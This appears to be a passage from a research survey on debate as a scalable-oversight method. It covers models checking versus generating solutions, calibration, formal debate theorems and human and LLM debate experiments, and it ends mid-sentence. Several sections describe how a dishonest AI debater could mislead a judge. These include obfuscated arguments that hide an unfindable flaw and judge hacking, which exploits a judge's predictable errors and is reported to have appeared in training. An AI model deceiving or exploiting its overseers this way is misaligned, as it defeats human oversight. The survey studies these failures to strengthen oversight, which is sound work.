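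The researchers therefore examined the internal computation of four open-weight models. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to distinguish sound solutions from flawed ones. In OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on solutions that the model had graded correctly, but worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had graded as sound.

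This is weaker evidence than it appears. The model's verdict was right in all of the probe's training examples, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead of detecting the flaw, in which case it would fail whenever the model was fooled. Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on examples that included the fooled cases, and it still did little better than chance on them. However, in their breakdown by type of flaw, a probe trained on all of the groups identified 84% of the shuffled solutions, while the model's own verdicts caught only 23%. For shuffled steps, at least, the network seems to represent the disorder even when the model approves the solution.

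Sun and colleagues next tested cause and effect by copying internal numbers from one run of a model to another, much as Kale and colleagues did with their stories about Alice. They took flawed solutions that the model had judged correct and raised the final answer by one, making it wrong. They recorded the model's internal numbers at the altered answer and inserted them while the model was reading the original solution. In 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, its verdict on the original solution changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

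The correct final answer is therefore one reason the model approved the solution. But a wrong final answer is a good reason to reject a solution, so the change in verdict does not mean that the model detected the bad reasoning. In one example from the paper, the model rejected the altered solution because of a wrong coefficient in the final answer and did not criticize the empty argument before it.

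### Training as an explanation

DeepSeek R1 is a transformer, and the other eight models are generally assumed to be. If they are, the spread from 25% to 83% must come from something that differs between transformers.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards a model for correct final answers. A model earns this reward even if some of its steps are invalid, and it gets little practice at finding errors in steps it didn't write. But they acknowledge that they did not test training objectives directly. A direct test would train one copy of a network on final answers and another on judging steps, then compare how the two copies grade.

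According to *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), reasoning models asked to verify a solution sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead, probably because of their training. A small amount of fine-tuning on examples of verification mostly fixed this and related problems. Fine-tuning doesn't change a model's architecture, so at least some poor checking can be corrected without a new design.

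However, training a model to check answers does not guarantee that it will check them well. Sun and colleagues also tested three process reward models, which are trained to assess each step of a solution, and a decision model called Jev. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) explains that Jev answers questions only with choices, scores and probabilities, and never writes text. The four models' accuracy on the flawed solutions ranged from 41.6% to 67.8%.

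Process reward models may check reasoning poorly because of how their training data is labeled. Developers often label a step by letting a language model continue from it several times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap in the reasoning as it continues, so a bad step may get a good label. If this conjecture is right, a model that is better at producing answers can generate worse training data for checkers.

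The comparison with people is even weaker evidence about architecture, because human participants differ from language models in upbringing, motives and experience of being misled, as well as in brain design. Sun and colleagues themselves emphasise the social incentives that teach people to be wary of bad arguments.

The gap between checking answers and producing them can change direction within one model. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 18 points better at checking facts than at producing them. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it solved at least 94.7% of the problems but caught only 78.9% of the flawed solutions, a difference of at least 15.8 points in the other direction. The reasoning settings differed, but the architecture presumably did not. A capability profile therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of task the judge will face. Even those figures would not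 be enough to forecast debate results, because experiments have found that the gap does not predict when debate helps.

### State-space and diffusion models

Comparisons between model families do not always provide evidence about architecture. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) detected one model's errors by measuring how low a probability a second model assigned to its answers. On a test of general knowledge, this worked about as well when the second model was no more capable than the first, and they took this as a sign that "architectural diversity" was responsible. But their models, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, are all transformers, and differences in training data could explain the result equally well.

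Gorbett and Jana also found that asking the second model whether an answer was correct worked much worse than measuring its surprise at the answer. A comparison of checking ability across architectures would have to use the same method for each, because otherwise a difference in method might look like a difference in skill.

No published study appears to have tested whether an ordinary state-space or diffusion language model checks answers better than it produces them. The closest work on state-space models is *M1* (2025), which presents a reasoning model built with Mamba layers and reports how often at least one of several attempts at a problem is right and how often the most common answer is right (majority voting). *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats an improvement from majority voting as evidence of a generation-verification gap.

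Voting does not require the model to judge its answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors over many different wrong answers, a vote among enough attempts will usually pick the right one, even if the model cannot recognise it. *Thinking Slow, Fast* (2025), which studies Mamba models distilled from Llama, selects answers by quality, but a separate reward model scores them.

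There is more evidence on diffusion models, though it is also indirect. In *Prefix-Denoising Consistency*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) kept the beginning of a diffusion model's answer and had the model regenerate the rest. Right answers reappeared more reliably than wrong ones. A vote among three regenerated answers beat the original answer in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test, by up to 5.7 percentage points. Like other voting methods, this measures the consistency of a model's answers rather than its ability to judge them.

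*Prism* (2026) comes closer, because it uses a diffusion model's own yes-or-no verdicts to discard unpromising attempts, and it reports large gains on three models. A later comparison in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains. For a fine-tuned version of the diffusion model LLaDA, Prism raised average accuracy on five tests from 35.3% to 37.3% but lowered it on both programming tests. The comparison's implementation of Prism also chose the final answer by majority vote, so the gain in average accuracy may not come from the verdicts.

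Oh and colleagues trained a checker that reuses LLaDA's network and adds about 1% to its parameters. When this checker decided which parts of an answer to regenerate, average accuracy rose to 43.4%. The network can evidently support useful checking after extra training, but the experiment does not show how well LLaDA checks answers without that training.

Their experiments on small Sudoku puzzles also give a reason to doubt that diffusion models can easily correct their own mistakes just because they can revise text. A linear probe on LLaDA's internal activations found wrong digits better than the model's stated probabilities did. But when the researchers used the answer key to erase every wrong digit in 77 failed puzzles and let the model fill them in again, the remaining text still supported the original mistakes, and the model solved only 6 of the puzzles.

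LLaDA is a transformer, so even a direct measurement of its gap between checking and producing answers would mainly show the effects of diffusion training and generation. A better test of architecture would repeat the invented-facts experiment on Waleffe and colleagues' matched transformer and state-space models, after training both to answer questions. Compute should not be much of an obstacle, since Davidson and colleagues used only about 1,000 GPU hours for their main results on eight models, not counting the search for good training settings.

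## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A judge that is right 80% of the time is more useful if its confidence also indicates which verdicts to doubt. Suppose a model answers ten questions and states 80% confidence in each answer. If it is well calibrated, about eight answers will be right. If only six are right, its confidence was 20 percentage points too high on these questions. But ten answers are too few to show that the model is overconfident in general, because a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

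The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m - c_m|.$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $m$, $a_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $c_m$ is their average confidence. If the model also gives ten answers at 60% confidence and gets six right, the second group has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the error over all twenty answers is half of 0.2, or 0.1.

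This model could reduce its calibration error to zero by stating 60% confidence every time, since it got 12 of 20 answers right. But as *CALIBER* (2026) points out, giving every answer the same confidence doesn't show which ones are wrong. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false statements, the best-calibrated method had an AUROC of 0.527, while a badly calibrated one reached 0.638.

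Oversight needs both properties. An overseer might accept a judge's verdicts above 90% confidence and send the rest to a person. If the judge is calibrated, at most about a tenth of the accepted verdicts will be wrong. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) tested a rule like this on question-answering models. After the researchers corrected the models' raw confidence, rejecting low-confidence questions lowered the error rate to roughly the chosen level. The correction mattered because GPT-4o Mini's raw confidence was exactly 100% on 45.7% of the questions in one test. Confidence can also be used to weight the votes of several judges, but an overconfident judge then gets too much weight.

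A model can also use its confidence to decide when to decline a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score for answering, calculated from the model's confidence $p$, is then $p - 9(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9.

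### A bound that applies to any architecture

Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a calibrated model has to make up some facts. Kalai and colleagues extended this argument by relating the errors a model generates to its ability to recognise errors. This relation applies to *base models*, which have been trained only to predict text.

They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones. The generation error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that the model produces a text in $E$. For the classification error rate, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$, they imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly from $E$. The model classifies a text as valid if its probability of generating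 that text is above $1/|E|$. Then, for any base model,

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's own texts score above the threshold and how often training texts do.

When a model answers questions, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about half a percentage point. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test items and $\delta$ is zero, it must give a wrong birthday at least about 19.5% of the time.

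The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the classification error rate, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects, and their contribution to the classification error rate is half the share of training texts that fall there. The share of the model's own texts that fall there is the same to within $\delta$. Valid texts make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's share, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and the model generates each with probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest of that share is errors, and adding the two parts gives the bound.

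None of these steps depends on how the model computes its probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't rely on transformers or next-word prediction. It therefore also covers state-space and diffusion models. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers often report only a bound on the probability a diffusion model assigns to a text. The proof still applies, because it only requires that this probability exists.

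The theorem does not make false statements inevitable, because a model can avoid them by always saying "I don't know", though its $\delta$ will then be large. Under the theorem, good classification also does not guarantee good generation, which is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can check half-learned facts they cannot produce.

Architecture can still affect the size of the terms. The trigram models of the 1980s predicted each word from only the previous two, so they could not use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". Kalai and colleagues show that such a model must get at least half of these completions wrong. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the limit comes from the data instead. Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of them appear only once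 in the training data.

### How training changes calibration

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibrated models. If a model gives its preferred answers a 70% probability but only 60% of them are right, it could predict better by shifting some probability to other answers, and training should find such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers does not push the model toward calibration in this way. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, show that this reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single right response. They argue that the resulting certainty carries over to similar questions that the model gets wrong.

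*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5, which flattens its probabilities, largely fixed the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

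Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how well confidence matched accuracy in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size, while many models with further training were overconfident.

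Their most controlled comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B, which share an architecture and a pretraining run. One was the base model, one was trained on example responses, and one was also trained on people's or models' preferences between responses. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

The same model can be well calibrated in one setting and poorly calibrated in another. Base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems directly became underconfident when they reasoned first. On school mathematics, the most common of a model's 50 answers to a problem was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the 50 agreed on it. A calibration score therefore describes a model used in a particular way, so a debate judge that reasons before its verdict needs to be tested with that reasoning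 included.

More recent work shows that reinforcement learning can either harm or help calibration. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for right answers, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They then had the model state its confidence after its answer, and rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately. The resulting model had an expected calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and was as accurate as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

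### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, when it fails to answer correctly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%.

The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The same firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The different effort settings might explain some of the spread.

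Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate. It measures how readily a model guesses, which is related to calibration but not the same. A perfectly calibrated model that always gave its best guess, however unlikely, would have a rate near 100%, while a model that declined every question would score 0% whether or not it could predict which questions it would answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard.

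Developers have reason to encourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right raises the expected score. Willingness to guess can also fall without a loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy did not fall.

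We can't tell from the figures whether architecture contributes, because developers disclose too little. According to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best in Class*, Google did not disclose that earlier model's architecture details, size or training methods. No detailed account of the four newer models' architectures appears to be public either.

### Diffusion and state-space models

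*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream with left-to-right models of similar size, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On tests of trivia, school mathematics and science, the diffusion model had the higher calibration error in five of six comparisons. On trivia, LLaDA's average confidence was 99.9%, but only 18.5% of its answers were right. Llama 3 averaged 83.7% confidence and 54.5% accuracy.

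Yadav and colleagues attribute diffusion models' high confidence to how they generate text, because the model fixes each token when that token's probability peaks. They call this a matter of architecture, but the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream are both transformers, and the explanation concerns the generation procedure.

The measurement may also exaggerate the difference. The researchers calculated a diffusion model's confidence from the finished answer, with the text on both sides of each token visible, which makes most tokens look nearly certain. For the left-to-right models, they used only the preceding text. The paired models also differed in training data and accuracy. LLaDA's confidence was so uniformly high that its calibration error was close to its error rate, and it was better calibrated than Llama 3 only on mathematics, where it was also more accurate.

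LLaDA's confidence still helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On the science questions its AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.520 for Llama 3. A correction like Kadavath and colleagues' temperature adjustment might therefore remove much of the overconfidence. The training objective could also matter. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found overconfidence in every kind of language model it tested, but more of it in models trained to fill in masked words.

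No published study appears to have compared the calibration of state-space language models with that of transformers trained on the same data. The closest evidence is on false or unfaithful output, where *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) found no overall difference between transformers, recurrent models (including Mamba) and hybrids.

Scores on individual tasks did differ. On questions about obscure facts, FalconMamba scored 0.7 out of 100 and Falcon, a comparable transformer, scored 17.5. When the task was to give a well-known proverb an unusual ending, FalconMamba scored 58.8 and Falcon 38.9. The models' training also differed, so architecture may not be the cause. Poor recall also doesn't imply poor calibration, because a model that recalls few obscure facts is still calibrated if it has low confidence in its answers about them.

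Researchers could run a better test by giving Waleffe and colleagues' matched models the same multiple-choice questions, scoring the text of each option instead of its letter, and comparing the models' calibration errors.

### What a new architecture would have to change

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains when ordinary training calibrates a model. It considers losses, such as squared error, that are lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. A model is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its stated probabilities would noticeably reduce this loss. Training can reach that point if the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments itself.

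Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability along a fixed S-shaped curve, which is not always flexible enough to be well calibrated. In one of the paper's examples, the true probability goes from 0 to one half to 1 in two sudden steps. The curve cannot follow these steps, so even the best fit is badly calibrated.

Deep networks can make these adjustments with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues do not discuss state-space models, but these also stack many layers, so they should be able to make the same adjustments. A new architecture could directly harm calibration if it could not adjust its probabilities this way. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also requires that the model be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

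An architecture could also improve calibration by representing uncertainty in its computation. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) replaces some of a transformer's deterministic units with probabilistic ones. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) restructures trained transformers and reports better calibration on vision and language tests. Both keep much of the transformer, so improving calibration may not require a new architecture.

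A state-space judge that forgets part of a long debate will be less accurate, but it can stay calibrated if its confidence falls by the same amount. Researchers could check this by padding a short debate with irrelevant text and comparing how much the judge's accuracy and confidence drop.

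## What the theorems about debate assume of debaters and judge

The mathematical theory of debate holds for every architecture, because its theorems describe debaters and judges only by what they can compute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for example, allows a debater to be any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, that can also consult human judgments. Transformers and state-space models both fit this description. The theorems do require that the debaters be able to find certain arguments and that the judge get certain questions right.

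### How a short debate settles a long question

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that answers "true" or "false" in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that it can work out itself, a class of problems known as P. If one debater proposes a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as large Sudoku grids. This larger class is NP. If Bob may reply to Alice, she wins under perfect play when she has a statement $x$ that convinces the judge whatever reply $y$ Bob gives:

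$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that for every reply". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

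Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second count is wrong and challenges it. Alice then says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob again challenges the second count, and Alice assigns one prime to 13 and 14 and one to 15 and 16. When Bob challenges the last pair, she has to name a prime, and says 15. The judge divides 15 by 3 and awards Bob the win.

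If the total is false, the total for at least one half must also be false, so Bob always has something to challenge. Each challenge halves the range, so a dispute about a billion numbers takes about 30 challenges. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end.

The judge doesn't need a good memory either. Irving and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the judge sees only a few statements at a time. A state-space model that no longer retains the opening speech could therefore judge the prime debate, since it needs only the latest claim and its two parts. Bob's task is harder because he must know which count is wrong.

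### What the first theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. If Bob could not count primes, he might challenge the half that Alice had counted correctly, and her false total would win. In practice, Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Developers can match the debaters' strength for any architecture by having one network play both sides.

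But a network may not learn to debate well by playing against itself. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They know of no theory that rules this out. Some architectures might learn the game better than others, but the theorem does not address this because it shows only that a winning strategy exists.

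The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake within its limits. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve, but they leave open whether people reach it. One reason for doubt is *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If both debaters accept a premise that the judge rejects, Bob may build a sound refutation on it and still lose.

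If the judge makes no errors and the debaters have unlimited computing power, a debater can refute a lie about any problem in PSPACE. For real judges and debaters, the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is a separate assumption.

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits came close to meeting the theorem's conditions without using transformers. The judge was a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, and the debaters were a search algorithm that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge freely. Given six random pixels, the judge classified 59.4% of digits correctly. This rose to 74.4% when the debaters chose the pixels, or to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. The 74.4% is the fairer figure to compare with 59.4%, because the commitment left the judge with two digits to choose from instead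 of ten. Debate can evidently help a judge that isn't a transformer, at least in a game this simple.

### Lies whose flaw neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics problems with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

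They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks some number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't say which, since a debater who could always tell would be able to factor the number.

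Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and that a failure to find the error therefore means little. But they also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of these is false, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true. She can defend each by splitting it the same way. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 parts, one of which is false. If Bob can only guess where to look, he has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

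An honest argument of the same length would look almost the same, but all 1,024 parts would be true. Bob's only objection to either argument would be that it might contain an error somewhere. Making the debaters equally able doesn't solve this problem, because Alice doesn't know where the error is either.

The judge's calibration also matters. In honest physics arguments that had already reached about 30 steps but were less than half written out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step to favour the honest side. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 74%, but at 96% per step it falls to 29%. The judge therefore has to distinguish 96% from 99% to know whether to believe the conclusion.

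The problem is most serious when a debater knows the answer from experience or intuition and has to translate it into steps that a layperson can follow. Even if its intuition is good, the debater may be unable to find errors in arguments made of such steps. Whatever its architecture, a debater that solves problems well but misses gaps in somebody else's solution, like the reasoning models that Sun and colleagues tested, would do poorly against a dishonest opponent.

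### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest debater has far more. One technique behind this is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a procedure and the other points to a wrong step. The second debater can find the error because he can carry out the procedure himself. The protocol therefore needs a procedure that the debaters can run in full, which excludes questions whose explicit arguments are too long for them to write out.

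*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) relaxes this requirement. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then challenge one of his estimates. In the logic example, Bob could give 50% to both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". Because Alice doesn't know which is false, she would have no reliable way to show that either estimate was too low.

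This works only if the problem has a *stable* decomposition, one in which small errors about the parts do not change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the guarantee: it holds on average over many questions rather than for each one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on Alice's.

Li and colleagues remove both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In their protocol, Bob may either choose a part of Alice's argument to examine or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. Suppose everybody agrees that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random,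 he will catch a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If Alice had said 50 papers, Bob could win by pointing out that a single false claim could change the result, and that he might have to check all 50 to find it.

The measure of sensitivity, $\rho$, is 4 in the example with two-thirds support. It is the optimum of a linear program (a standard kind of optimisation problem) whose solution also gives how often Bob should pick each part. If the debate goes through $d$ levels of claims, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With 99 parts per claim and three levels, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims. Bob would catch a lie in a single run of the protocol with probability at least $4^{-3} = 1/64$, so about 190 runs would be enough for a 95% chance of catching it.

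Bob no longer needs to know where the error is, but an honest Alice still has to know which of her claims are true, and she needs an argument that still holds despite a few mistakes. A proof in which all 99 steps must hold has a $\rho$ of 99, so random checking saves nothing. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. This limit comes from the structure of the question, so a new architecture would not remove it, though a more capable debater might find a more robust argument.

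### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is expensive, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how few bits of the question and transcript a judge must read to decide correctly. They call this number the *debate query complexity*. Suppose Alice writes down the result of each step in a computation with a million elementary steps, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the step, Alice's result for it, and the two inputs to the step, which makes 23 bits in all. In general, a computation with $s$ steps needs at most

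$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For harder problems, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out the judge's own computation for Bob to check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question a million bits long needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is optimistic as a general figure, because their bound would be 43 if the judge's computation took a trillion steps, though 43 is still very few. The more important limitation is that they assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob always knows which step is wrong. They leave open whether the number stays small when the debaters are limited, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters cannot use. Each query also reads only one bit, which is much easier than deciding whether a paper is sound.

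### Judges that make mistakes

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) argue that debate could make training reward the behaviour developers want if training explores enough alternative strategies, the obfuscated arguments problem is solved, and the human input is good. Their conclusion about the trained system's safety applies only to low-stakes uses and requires training to continue during use.

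Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes debate as a shortcut through a procedure that is impractical to run in full and that uses human input at its end points. The procedure must give a safe answer if it were run in full, which is possible with some human errors, but not with too many in unknown places.

Judging errors that debaters can predict are much more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a debate could end at any of 1,000 claims, and the judge is wrong about ten of them. If the debaters cannot tell which ten, the judge will err in about 1% of debates. A dishonest debater who knows which ten and can steer the debate to one of them may win almost every time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that this behavior, called judge hacking, has already appeared in training.

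According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes diverse juries as a possible remedy. If three judges were each wrong about 10% of claims, independently of one another, their majority vote would be wrong about only 2.8%. If all three made the same mistakes, the majority would still be wrong about 10%.

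Even with an independent jury, a dishonest debater can exploit some claims. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that a jury be reliable on the worst claim a debater can steer it to, not just on the average claim. Carro and colleagues' experiments with juries do not test this, because their debaters argued for fixed statements.

Debate outside the theorems therefore depends on several abilities that experiments can test:

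- The honest debater can find errors that the judge would miss, and can explain them in terms the judge understands.
- The judge can decide the narrower question that remains after the debate, even if it could not have answered the original one.
- The judge's confidence is accurate enough to show which verdicts to trust.
- When the debaters are equally skilled, the judge is easier to convince of the truth than of a falsehood.
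- A debater trained to win over the judge cannot learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

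## Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Many debate experiments that hide a text from the judge use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, assign one to each debater, and let both quote from the text.

These experiments used both people and language models as debaters and judges, which provides a rough check on whether the results depend on transformers.

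### Early experiments

In the earliest experiments, arguments did not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to support each argument with up to three short quotations. The judges had 90 seconds to look through the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments as well. Judges did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the quotations but not the arguments.

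The two arguments didn't respond to each other, which might have been the problem. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and gave the judges up to five minutes. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Arguments may add little when a judge can already skim the story and read well-chosen quotations.

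In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) tested debates in which the judge saw none of the story. Two copies of Claude 2, trained with reinforcement learning to convince the judge, each wrote one speech without seeing the other's. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, was trained on the correct answers at the same time, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time, so the answers themselves must have contained clues.

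The debaters became more persuasive, but greater skill had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy when both sides were equally skilled. A difference in skill between them had a large effect.

Michael and colleagues recruited better debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team. Their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project and the group of debaters changed over time.

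Their error analysis suggests why an opponent helped. In 52% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence that a more skilled debater might have used.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Consultancy did well partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. When arguing for the wrong answer, it deceived the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one.

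Debate can therefore beat consultancy when no transformers are involved, and it can fail to do so when the debaters are transformers that argue worse than people.

### How persuasive debaters helped judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured debaters' persuasiveness directly. They built 20 debaters from four language models and had them debate one another. A debater's *win rate* is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Because some answers are easier to defend, each pair of debaters swapped sides and the researchers averaged the results. They then fitted an Elo rating $E$ to each debater, as in chess, so that debater 1's average win rate against debater 2 is approximately

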